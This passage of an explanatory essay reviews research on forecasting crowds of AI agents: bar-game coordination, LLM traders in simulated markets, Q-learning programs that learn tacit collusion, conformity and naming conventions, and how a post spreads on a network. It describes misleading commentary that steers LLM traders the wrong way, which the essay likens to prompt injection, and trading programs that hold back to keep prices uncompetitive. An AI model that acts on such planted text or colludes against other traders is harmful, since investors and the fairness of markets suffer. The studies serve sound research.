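The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so models trained on human text could easily make the same mistakes. The agents were also nearly always 90% to 100% confident, so there was little information for the price to aggregate. The results might be quite different in a stock market, where traders hold different information.

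### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Agents can have a low effective number without sharing a fault. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The number of yes votes per package had a variance of 1.17, about three times the 0.38 that independent votes would give, so the paper estimates that the five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. But the same calculation would count five perfect judges as one, because they would always agree.

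Hard questions cause a similar problem. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and every model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one. Two models that answer each question independently will still tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.375 over the whole test.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, using a statistical model from psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced most of the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

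But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues ran the analysis on OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among them almost vanished, because the method treated the questions those models got wrong as hard. As they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some sufficiently flexible description of the questions makes the models look independent. So one can't say how alike models are without choosing what to compare them with.

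Much of this dispute doesn't matter for forecasting what a crowd of agents will pick. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so their analysis counts a wrong option that all the models choose as a difficult item and does not treat agreement on it as a sign of excess similarity. But a forecaster only needs to know that the agents will all pick it. Agreement on right answers matters too. If every shopping agent correctly finds the cheapest suitable toothpaste, they all buy the same one, even though they make no errors that could be correlated.

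The argument does give reason to doubt that a value of r measured in one setting applies in another. An r of 0.70 on popular misconceptions is little evidence about r among agents that set prices or bid for advertising, and an r measured on this year's models may not hold for next year's. The only reliable way to find r for a particular kind of choice is to measure it on those choices.

### Can agents split up when they should?

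Researchers can measure agents' choices directly with the El Farol bar problem, in which going out is worthwhile only if enough others stay home. Agents that think alike should do badly at it. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 games with three or four agents and room for one or two. An agent won a point if it went and there was room, or if it stayed away and the bar was overcrowded. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds.

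Mori and Johnson compared the models with agents that go at random, with the probability that fills the room on average. For four agents and two places, this is one half. That baseline suits a shared goal such as running a power grid, but the models were told to maximise their own points. The table adds a second baseline, the equilibrium of the game under its payoffs. An agent wins by going if at most one of the other three goes, and by staying if all three go. If each of the others goes with probability p, these two chances are equal when p is about 0.65.

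| Four agents, room for two | Rounds that were overcrowded |
|---|---|
| Each goes at random half the time | 31% |
| Each goes at random 65% of the time (equilibrium) | 57% |
| Small models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku) | 54% |
| Large models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 73% |

So the small models crowded the room about as often as selfish players would in equilibrium, and only the large ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson warn that these runs differed in the personalities the prompts assigned and in how the agents randomised, as well as in model size.

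The paper's explanation is that models that reason alike move together, and it gives the same variance formula as above. But four agents that each went 74% of the time, independently of one another, would overcrowd the room just as often as the large models did. In the three-agent games where the paper measured correlation, the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round, although the measure is unreliable when agents go nearly every time. The agents seem to have shared a tendency to go, which makes the total easy to forecast because the room is usually too full.

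The agents' lean depended heavily on the prompt. In games with three agents and room for one, equilibrium play overcrowds half the rounds. Three agents prompted as optimists overcrowded 89% of rounds, three trend-followers 81%, three contrarians 70% and three cautious agents 25%. Although the contrarians were told to be different, they all received the same instruction and often made the same choice.

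Copies of a model did move together in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), which ran ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, for 20 rounds of the bar game. Each visitor earned 10 if fewer than seven agents came and lost 2 otherwise, and staying home earned 1. By default, each agent saw its own record and the previous round's attendance. The experiment then varied the number of links between agents from none to all 90 possible, with each link letting one agent see what another had done.

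They report the group's total earnings, with later rounds counting slightly less. The other rows here follow from the payoffs.

| Ten agents, 20 rounds | Group's earnings |
|---|---|
| Six go every time | 821 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 510 |
| Language models, no links | 192 |
| Everybody stays home | 128 |
| Language models, all links | 125 |

Ten agents flipping coins would have earned more than twice as much as ten copies of the model. Letting agents see more made results worse overall, though the decline wasn't steady. In the logs, agents tended to move away from whatever the agents they watched had just done, so if they all watched the same agents, they would all move away at once. Ilami and Heydari chose the bar's capacity and a prompt that recommends the bar so that attendance would swing, which favours this result. They also tested only one model. Still, the experiment shows that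 copies of a model can synchronise without any way to communicate.

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports much steadier attendance with 20 copies of GPT-4o. The agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle, kept memories and could talk to anyone nearby. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside, and only those agents could tell. In all ten runs, attendance rose to the limit and then settled slightly above it.

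The copies could behave differently because each had its own position, memories and conversations. They chose again at each of 1,000 steps, so an agent could leave when the bar filled up. Agents stayed put in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those who had been inside longer were less likely to leave. One agent in one run repeatedly left to make room for the others, though its prompt didn't tell it to.

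The prompt gave the agents no payoff or goal, so they weren't trying to win anything, and the experiment is weak evidence about competition. It does show how much a total can depend on what a model has absorbed in training. When Takata and colleagues changed only the word "bar" to "library", the agents mostly went in one by one instead of first gathering in groups outside. Someone who knew only the floor plan and the crowding rule would have had no reason to expect a difference, but a forecaster with access to GPT-4o could have found it by running the simulation with each word.

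## Do AI agents remove forecastable patterns from the markets they trade in?

In the El Farol experiments, nobody could earn money from knowing that the room was usually too full. In a share market, a trader who notices that a crowd leans one way can bet against it within seconds, and the bet moves the price. A correct forecast pays almost immediately, an order costs little, and a better price for one trader is a worse one for another. If AI agents remove forecastable patterns anywhere, they should do so in share markets. The conditions in doubt are about the agents themselves, which may all make the same mistake or stop competing with one another.

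### Prices that follow value

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single stock whose true value the researchers controlled. The value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. Some of the traders were language-model agents, all running on the same model, and the rest were noise traders. In each round, an agent saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the value, and then chose how many shares to buy or sell. The price rose when the traders were net buyers and fell when they were net sellers.

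While the price is still near 100 and the value is 120, anyone who knows the value can forecast a rise. The average gap between price and value therefore measures how much of this pattern the traders fail to remove. With each of the three models tested, the gap shrank steadily as agents replaced noise traders.

The rule that sets the price accounts for much of this. Let s be the share of traders that are agents, b the number of shares each agent buys for every dollar by which the value exceeds the price, and δ the rise in price when the average trader buys one share. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, each round shrinks the gap to

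(1 − δsb) × the old gap.

Ross and colleagues measured b and the average gap for markets containing only agents. The last column of the table adds the time such agents would take to halve a gap if δ were 0.1.

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of gap | Average gap | Rounds to halve a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 5.7 |

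If agents like Sonnet made up only a fifth of the traders, halving the gap would take about 30 rounds, and the value stayed constant for only slightly longer than that. Sonnet scored highest of the three models on general tests but left the largest gap, because it placed the smallest orders. Three models are too few to tell whether more capable models usually trade more cautiously.

The agents received the estimate of value free in every round and only had to act on it, whereas Grossman and Stiglitz's traders had to pay for such an estimate. The experiment therefore did not test whether agents would find information that other traders had missed.

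### Seven models and one rumour

Agents also place orders for reasons other than the gap, such as a recent trend in the price. These orders cancel out if different agents place them independently. To check whether agents do, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each situation, removed the part of the order that the gap explained, and correlated the remainder for all 21 pairs of models.

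The correlation was higher for more capable pairs. Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects, and by ratings based on people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena. These scores, together with whether the two models shared a developer, explained 58% and 48% of the differences in correlation between pairs. The variance formula for correlated agents implies that averaging the orders of ever more models could not push the variance of this leftover part below about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, which is about the reduction that averaging two independent models would give.

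The evidence that capability causes the similarity is weaker than the statistics suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Some of the similarity may also come from good judgment, since all the models saw the same trends and analysts' opinions, and two sensible people might respond to them alike.

Ross and colleagues also found that models from the same company were not significantly more alike, and concluded that buying models from more companies would not remove the main cause of correlation. But they list two models from each of four companies, and any seven of those eight include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to detect much. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and found that those from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers.

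Agreement among traders helps when they agree on the right value. Ross and colleagues tested what happens when they don't agree on the right value by showing every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round of the simulated market. In one version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions, and all three models still tracked the value better than noise traders alone. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one.

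The misleading commentary reversed the earlier result, and the price strayed further from the true value as the number of agents rose. When every trader was an agent, the average gap was five to seven times what it was with noise traders alone. The table shows how often an agent's order pushed the price towards the true value.

| Model | Mixed commentary | Misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
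| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

Suppose the value has just jumped to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that believes the estimate of 120 is 25% to 30% too high puts the value between 92 and 96, so it sells when it should buy. Every agent reads the same commentary, so adding agents increases the selling.

Nobody in this market could correct the price, because every trader was either a misled agent or a noise trader. Suppose instead that a share m of the agents values the share at 94 and the others ignore the commentary and value it at 120, with both groups trading equally hard for each dollar of gap. The price then settles where their orders balance, at

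94m + 120(1 − m).

The price is 107 if half the agents are misled and about 117 if a tenth are. If the commentary stopped and the price recovered, the sceptics would profit and have more money to trade with next time. But as Shleifer and Vishny showed, traders who are right may run out of money while they wait.

Whoever writes the commentary gains the most from such a market, because they know which way the agents will trade. They can buy while the agents sell and then stop publishing, a strategy that resembles prompt injection.

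These experiments don't directly test the claim in the title that better models can create riskier systems. Every simulated market contained copies of a single model, so Ross and colleagues could not compare a varied population with a uniform one. They also left the effect of population size for later work. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did trade in the wrong direction most often after the misleading commentary, but volatility rose less with it than with the other two.

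### Agents that will not close a deal

In that simulation, a dealer was always ready to trade. On most exchanges, buyers and sellers have to find a price between them, usually in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid and an asking price meet. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith gave each person in a laboratory market a private limit, the most they could pay or the least they could accept. Although nobody knew anyone else's limit, prices moved close to the level at which supply equals demand.

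Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated one of these experiments with language-model agents. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had limits spaced 25 cents apart, from $0.75 to $3.25. Six buyers could pay $2 or more and six sellers could accept $2 or less, so theory predicts six trades at about $2, with total gains of $7.50. Each trader's gain is the difference between the price and their limit. Each model was tested in ten runs of five trading rounds.

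| Traders | Typical distance of prices from $2, round 1 | Round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
| Smith's human subjects | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported |

Prices in all three populations stayed further from $2 than prices among people did in every round. The table has no human figure for gains, so it shows the agents falling short of people only on price. Aldridge recounts that laboratory double auctions with people usually achieve nearly all the possible gains, while GPT-5.4 achieved as little as 36% in one round, or $2.70 of a possible $7.50.

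The agents lost these gains because most of their new offers improved on the best existing one by exactly $0.01. Such small steps protect the profit on a trade but make the trade less likely to happen. Closing a $1 gap between the best bid and the best asking price one cent at a time takes 100 turns, and all the agents together had only 300 turns in a round. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed and made between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round on average. Gemini agents accepted a gap of about 50 cents, so they traded more. More turns might have allowed more trades, but real traders also lose something by waiting.

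Random bidding can do better than this. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which programs bid at random, barred only from making trades at a loss, and achieved nearly the same gains as people. A random buyer with a limit of $3 might bid anything up to $3, so it often bids above the lowest asking price and trades at once. Together, the two experiments suggest that a double auction needs only occasional large bids to work, and that it fails when traders are too patient. They had different rules, so they don't prove that GPT-5.4 would lose to random bidders in the same market.

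A rival could easily have exploited some of these agents. When the other side had posted first, GPT-5.4 agents nearly always opened at their exact limit, revealing the worst price they would accept. Agents usually improved their price by one cent, so the size of the next improvement was also easy to guess. But the market price was harder to forecast than in Smith's experiment, where anyone who knew the traders' limits could have predicted a price very close to $2.

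Struski and colleagues warn from this that researchers need to know what the same agents would charge without cooperating before calling a price collusive. Other researchers have interpreted high prices and repeated one-cent undercutting among language-model sellers as evidence that the sellers were cooperating against buyers. But GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2 in every round, and nothing suggested that its buyers and sellers had a common plan.

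### Programs that learn to hold back

Two traders with the same private information about an asset push its price closer to its value when they compete than when they act as one. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied which of these two outcomes trading programs reach when they learn by trial and error. They adapted Kyle's market so that the same programs trade repeatedly, with a new asset each period. Each program knows what the asset will be worth. Noise traders place random orders, and another group of investors ignores the news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. The dealer sets a price that balances pricing errors against the cost of holding the asset.

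The programs use Q-learning, a simple method from reinforcement learning, and contain no language model. Each keeps a table with a row for every situation, described by the last price, the last value and the current value, and a column for every order size. An entry in the table estimates the total profit from placing that order in that situation. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

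new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + ρ × best entry in the next situation).

Dou and colleagues set α, the weight on the latest experience, to 0.01, and ρ, the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, to 0.95. A program starts by placing orders at random and gradually switches to whichever order has the highest entry. It has no information about how many rivals it has or how the dealer sets the price.

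When two such programs traded in a market, they earned more on average than competitors would, but less than a perfect cartel, at every level of noise trading tested. The earlier example can show what each program has to gain. The share will be worth $110, the dealers' first estimate is $100, and we assume that every share bought raises the price by half a cent.

| What the two programs do | Shares bought | Average price | Profit |
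|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 667 each | $106.67 | $2,222 each |
| Act as one | 500 each | $105.00 | $2,500 each |
| One breaks ranks | 750 and 500 | $106.25 | $2,813 and $1,875 |

A trader that stops holding back earns $313 more, but only until its rival responds. If the rival then trades competitively for two periods, the first trader earns $278 less in each, a loss worth $515 today when the discount factor ρ is 0.95. Two rational traders could therefore both hold back to avoid this punishment. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because each trader watches the price and punishes the other if the price moves too far.

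Q-learning programs can't reason about punishment, but Dou and colleagues explain how they can arrive at the same behaviour:

1. Early on, rivals order at random, and large orders earn the most against them, so every program starts to favour large orders.
2. Once all the programs place large orders, each earns less, and the entries for large orders fall.
3. Occasional random experiments reveal that small orders earn more in one kind of situation, when the last price moved only moderately with the news.
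4. All the programs then place small orders in that situation, so the price again moves only moderately and the same situation returns.
5. After a large price movement, large orders still have the highest entries, so all the programs switch to them for a while, which works as a punishment.

This mechanism works only if traders can tell from the last price whether one of them departed from the shared strategy. In the example, a departure moves the price by $1.25. A program can learn to recognise that if noise traders usually move the price by 25 cents, but not if they usually move it by $5. The mechanism also needs many investors who ignore the news. Without them, the dealer sets prices almost as in Kyle's model. In that model, dealers adjust the price more for each order when there is less noise trading, so noise moves the price just as much as before.

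When prices are too noisy for the programs to punish each other, they still trade cautiously because they all make the same learning mistake. Suppose a large order truly earns $10 on average and a small one $8. After some bad luck, a program's estimate for the large order falls to $5. The program then switches to small orders and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate stays at $5. If good luck had pushed the estimate up to $15, the program would have kept placing large orders and the estimate would have drifted back to $10. Underestimates therefore tend to persist. This affects large orders most, because noise traders' orders have a bigger effect on their profits. Each program ends up too cautious, and together they earn more than competing traders would.

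Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, when the programs colluded more, prices were less informative, pricing errors were larger and it was harder to trade without moving the price. By the N/(N + 1) result for Kyle's market, a large group that held back would keep much more information out of prices than two programs do.

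Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement or intent. The objection matters to lawyers, since antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. It doesn't affect the forecasting question, because the price still moves less than it would under competition, which leaves more profit for anyone else who learns the secret.

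### Would a larger crowd compete it away?

Dou and colleagues' baseline had only two programs, and collusion weakened as they added more. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) recounts a 2022 study by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues in which five or more competitors were enough to bring prices to the competitive level. Programs held back from competing only if they used the same learning method and began learning at the same time, and they took a very long time to learn to do so. Cartea and colleagues concluded that regulators need not worry.

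Pastushkov reached a different conclusion with 100 traders. In his market, each trader chooses whether to pay for information about an asset's next payoff and what share of its wealth to spend on the asset. The supply is fixed, so the price is the total money spent divided by the number of units, capped at the most that traders think a unit is worth. The traders would all gain if they all spent little.

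Competition should prevent that. If M traders all knew the payoff F and had plenty of money, and each chose its best spending given the others', the price would be

F × (M − 1) / M,

which is half the payoff with two traders and 99% of it with 100. Pastushkov's traders could not work this out, since they remembered only how well each of ten strategies had paid. They often settled on prices that were not competitive, even though there were 100 of them.

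In Cartea and colleagues' model, dealers quoted prices, whereas any trader in Pastushkov's could either quote prices or trade at prices others quoted. Pastushkov also found that when information was expensive, a market of traders who took account of their own effect on the price could be more efficient than a purely competitive one. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument may explain this, because traders who keep more profit can afford more research.

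Cartea and colleagues' two requirements are that trading firms use the same learning method and start at the same time. Rival firms would be much more likely to meet both if many of them bought the same program from one supplier.

The time programs need to learn is a more serious obstacle. Dou and colleagues stopped a simulation only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. An exchange that is open for 6.5 hours on 252 days a year has about 5.9 million trading seconds. If each period lasted one second, the fastest case would take more than three years and the slowest about 8,500. A firm could train its programs in a simulator first, but they would then have learned to hold back against simulated rivals.

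A newcomer could also undo the arrangement. Suppose two programs act as one and each buy 500 of the $110 shares, and a third trader learns the secret. The third trader does best by buying 500 too, which brings the price to $107.50 and earns that trader $1,250. If the secret costs less than $1,250 to learn, the newcomer should therefore enter. Three ordinary competitors would have produced the same price, so the two programs then gain nothing from holding back. Newcomers cannot enter a simulation with a fixed list of traders.

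### Owners who all want a higher price

In these models, traders' interests conflict because a buyer's profit is somebody else's loss. Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, point out that people who already own shares all gain on paper when the price rises. Their model has a market maker, who decides how strongly trades move the price, and a market taker, who decides how much to trade. Both hold cash and shares and learn to increase the value of their holdings, measured at the current price.

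Suppose the maker holds 60 shares and the taker 40, and the price rises by $1. The maker gains $60 and the taker $40. Foscari and colleagues split each gain into a shared part and a competitive part, much as Cheung and Tao did for games in general. The shared part is half their total gain, or $50 each. The competitive part is half the difference between their gains, which is $10 for the maker and −$10 for the taker. If only the competitive part existed, moving the price would help neither side on balance, and an equilibrium exists in which trades don't move it. The shared part gives both a reason to push the price up.

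The two sides can do so by letting purchases move the price more than sales. Suppose that half of all trades are purchases that raise the price by 2%, and half are sales that lower it by 1%. The average change in the logarithm of the price is then

0.5 × ln(1.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.99) = 0.0049 per trade,

so the price doubles relative to its fundamental level about every 142 trades. Foscari and colleagues proved that a broad class of learning rules reaches such overpricing in finite time if each step makes progress towards it on average. In small simulations, learners starting from many different points all moved in that direction. The two sides never communicate.

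Nothing in this model brings the price back down, because the share never pays a dividend or a final value, the two sides count gains at the market price without having to sell, and neither can sell short. Foscari and colleagues don't expect real prices to rise without limit, and say the model shows an incentive that other forces might offset. They also derive a testable prediction that learning programs should overprice shares but not prediction-market contracts. In a prediction market, every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it, so the traders' total holdings are zero and the shared part disappears.

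### Evidence from real prices

All these results come from simulations. Struski and colleagues used current commercial models and a real trading mechanism, but the goods and profits were imaginary. An advantage of simulation is that researchers know the true value and can measure exactly how wrong a price is. Nobody observes the true value of a real share, so researchers who study real prices test whether something known today forecasts tomorrow's returns, and whether those returns shrink once more traders can make the same forecast.

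In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, first released in 2023, the economists Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked language models whether a news headline was good or bad for a company's share price. They used headlines from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read what happened next. The answers helped forecast the next day's returns, especially for small companies and bad news, and larger models generally forecast better. The profits from trading on the answers fell as more investors adopted language models, which Lopez-Lira and Tang interpret as a sign of more efficient prices.

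Competition that removes forecastable patterns would produce this decline, but the same disputes arise as over published predictors. Adoption of language models has mostly gone up since 2022, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed steadily over the same years. The record is also short, and a strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio, estimated from one year of daily returns, has a standard error of about 1. Even if the true ratio were 2 in two successive years, the measured ratio would fall by 2 or more from the first year to the second about 8% of the time.

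Trading costs may explain why the forecasts worked best for small companies and bad news. Shares in small companies are expensive to trade, and profiting from bad news usually means selling short, which adds costs. A strategy based on daily news also replaces its holdings every day, so it incurs these costs far more often than a monthly strategy, and more of the pattern can remain.

Many traders using similar models could also create new patterns. People who give the same headline to the same model will usually get similar answers, so their trading moves the price in the direction of any shared error. If popular models misread a certain kind of headline, prices should overreact to it and then recover, and a trader with a better model could profit from the recovery. The simple strategies that Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola studied similarly left patterns that stronger strategies could exploit.

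Lopez-Lira and Tang's evidence concerns investors who use models to read news, which is a smaller step than handing the trading to an agent. Aldridge surveys the longer record of ordinary trading algorithms. A 2011 study found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quoted prices more informative. A 2014 study found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, as Ross's agents did when nobody misled them. In May 2010, however, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Aldridge reports that high-frequency traders worsened this "flash crash" but did not start it.

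Faster trading also seems to improve price efficiency most for companies that fewer people follow. When the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading in 2020, prices became significantly more efficient for small and medium-sized companies, but only marginally for large ones. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more.

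Fast algorithms have not removed every forecastable pattern. The prices of two closely related products, such as a fund that follows an index and a contract on the same index, move together over minutes but not over microseconds, because news reaches one price slightly before the other. For that moment, the second price is easy to forecast, and these opportunities recur throughout every trading day. Each firm that buys faster equipment forces its rivals to do the same, so competition raises the speed needed to profit from the pattern but does not remove it.

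Language-model agents can't take part in these races, because a model that needs one second to answer is a million times too slow for a race that lasts a microsecond. They would have to profit from slower patterns, such as prices that take a day to reflect bad news about a small company.

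## How well can the behaviour of a whole population of AI agents be forecast?

In a share market, anyone who can forecast the other traders has a reason to trade against them. Agents that pass on a news item, settle on a common name for something or follow one another's votes have no such reason, and in coordination games they do better when others can predict them. The remaining difficulty is finding the pattern in their behaviour, since no rival is trying to remove it.

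This is easier with language models than with people. A psychologist can rarely put the same person in the same situation 200 times, and the person would remember the earlier attempts. A researcher can do it with a model in a few minutes and count the answers. The method has three steps:

1. List the situations that an agent in the population may face, such as every possible number of contacts who disagree with it.
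2. Describe each situation in a prompt, query the model many times and record how often it makes each choice. These frequencies are the agent's response.
3. Calculate what happens when many agents with that response react to one another. A simulation can do this by drawing random numbers instead of querying the model. For large populations, an equation in which each agent reacts to the average behaviour of the others may be enough, which physicists call mean-field theory.

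### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) applied this to about the simplest possible case. Each agent in a group holds one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", and half the group starts with each. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support.

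Let m be the group's average opinion, where m = 1 if everyone holds k and m = −1 if everyone holds z. For nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent picks k was close to

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group holds k, so m = 0.2. If β = 2, the next agent picks k 69% of the time, so the majority grows. If β = 0.5, it picks k only 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks back towards an even split. The dividing line is β = 1.

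Above that line, a large group settles where m = tanh(βm), which gives a split of about 83 to 17 when β = 1.2 and 98 to 2 when β = 2. Complete agreement takes a stronger force in a larger group. When everybody agrees, each agent still strays with a probability of about e^(−2β). The average number of strays among N agents is therefore below one only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

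Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models β fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

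The response of newer models may not weaken in this way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), by De Marzo and four co-authors, measured the response of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The curve kept its shape, and β stayed about the same or rose slightly in larger groups. A forecaster has to measure β for each model and can't assume that large groups will fail to reach consensus.

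De Marzo and colleagues started every group evenly split between two opinions and swapped the opinions' names at random to cancel any preference for a letter. Under these conditions, someone who knew β exactly could be almost certain that nearly everyone would end up agreeing, but could predict which opinion they would agree on no better than a coin toss, because a few early random choices decide it.

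### A preference that no single agent shows

In practice models do have preferences, but testing an agent on its own may not reveal them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. Two agents, paired at random, each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five meetings, and the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population. When the list had ten names, all the agents came to use the same one, and for three of the four models this took no more than 15 rounds.

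With only two names to choose from, Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds picked each about half the time, yet the populations favoured one name over the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents react to mixed records. An agent that played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, picks M next 85% of the time. With the order reversed, an agent picks Q only 45% of the time. By their third meeting agents choose M 56% of the time, and this lead then reinforces itself because agents earn points by matching.

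A forecaster can still predict a population's behaviour by testing a single agent, provided the tests cover its possible memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's probabilities of choosing each word in a two-word game, given every possible memory, and used them to simulate populations of any size. The simulations closely matched populations in which the model made each choice.

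Larger populations were easier to forecast. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the number of agents grew. In a small group, luck in the first few meetings can establish either word. In a large group the luck averages out, so the outcome depends only on the tendency that all the copies share, which someone with access to the model can measure. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The favoured word also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", though single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

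However, the method takes much more computation when agents have longer memories. With two words, a meeting can leave four records, so an agent that remembers three meetings can have 64 possible full memories. With ten names and five meetings, the number is 100^5, or ten billion. Most of these would hardly ever occur, but a forecaster has to work out which ones matter.

### A thousand agents and one post

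On a social network, agents see only what the accounts they follow have done. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a political post. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share it at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts have shared the post, the model receives a prompt that describes a social media user who wants to maximise engagement, quotes the post, and gives the number of accounts the user follows that support it. The model answers yes or no. An agent that declines is asked again when another contact shares, but an agent can't undo a share.

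The agent's response is

f(m, k) = the chance of sharing when asked once, if m of its k contacts have shared.

Baumann and Starnini measured f by querying the model 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, with up to 155 contacts. This took about two million queries per post. They then had to allow for repeated chances. An agent with m sharing contacts has usually declined several times already, so the chance that it has shared by then is one minus the chance that it refused every time:

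F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If f is 0.2 with one sharing contact and 0.5 with two, then F is 0.2 with one and 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 with two.

The last step is to find a level of sharing that sustains itself. Let s be the share of agents that are seeds and q the chance that a given contact ends up sharing. Then

q = s + (1 − s) × (the average of F when each of an agent's other contacts shares with probability q).

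The calculation starts at q = 0 and repeats until q stops rising. A small change in the share of seeds can change the result sharply. For example, in a large random network where each agent has ten contacts and shares the post as soon as three of them have, the post reaches fewer than 8% of agents if 5% are seeds, but practically all of them if 6% are. The seed share at which this jump happens is the tipping point.

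The real responses were more gradual and differed between posts. When one of three contacts shared a post, the model shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time and the other posts between 2% and 23%. The table shows the theory's predictions of the share of seeds a post needs to reach half the population on three kinds of network.

| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs, 6 contacts on average |
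|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop migration | Not reached with 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Baumann and Starnini then ran the full populations, querying the model for every decision. The forecasts closely matched the posts' final reach, including the tipping points, although the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted from its measured response.

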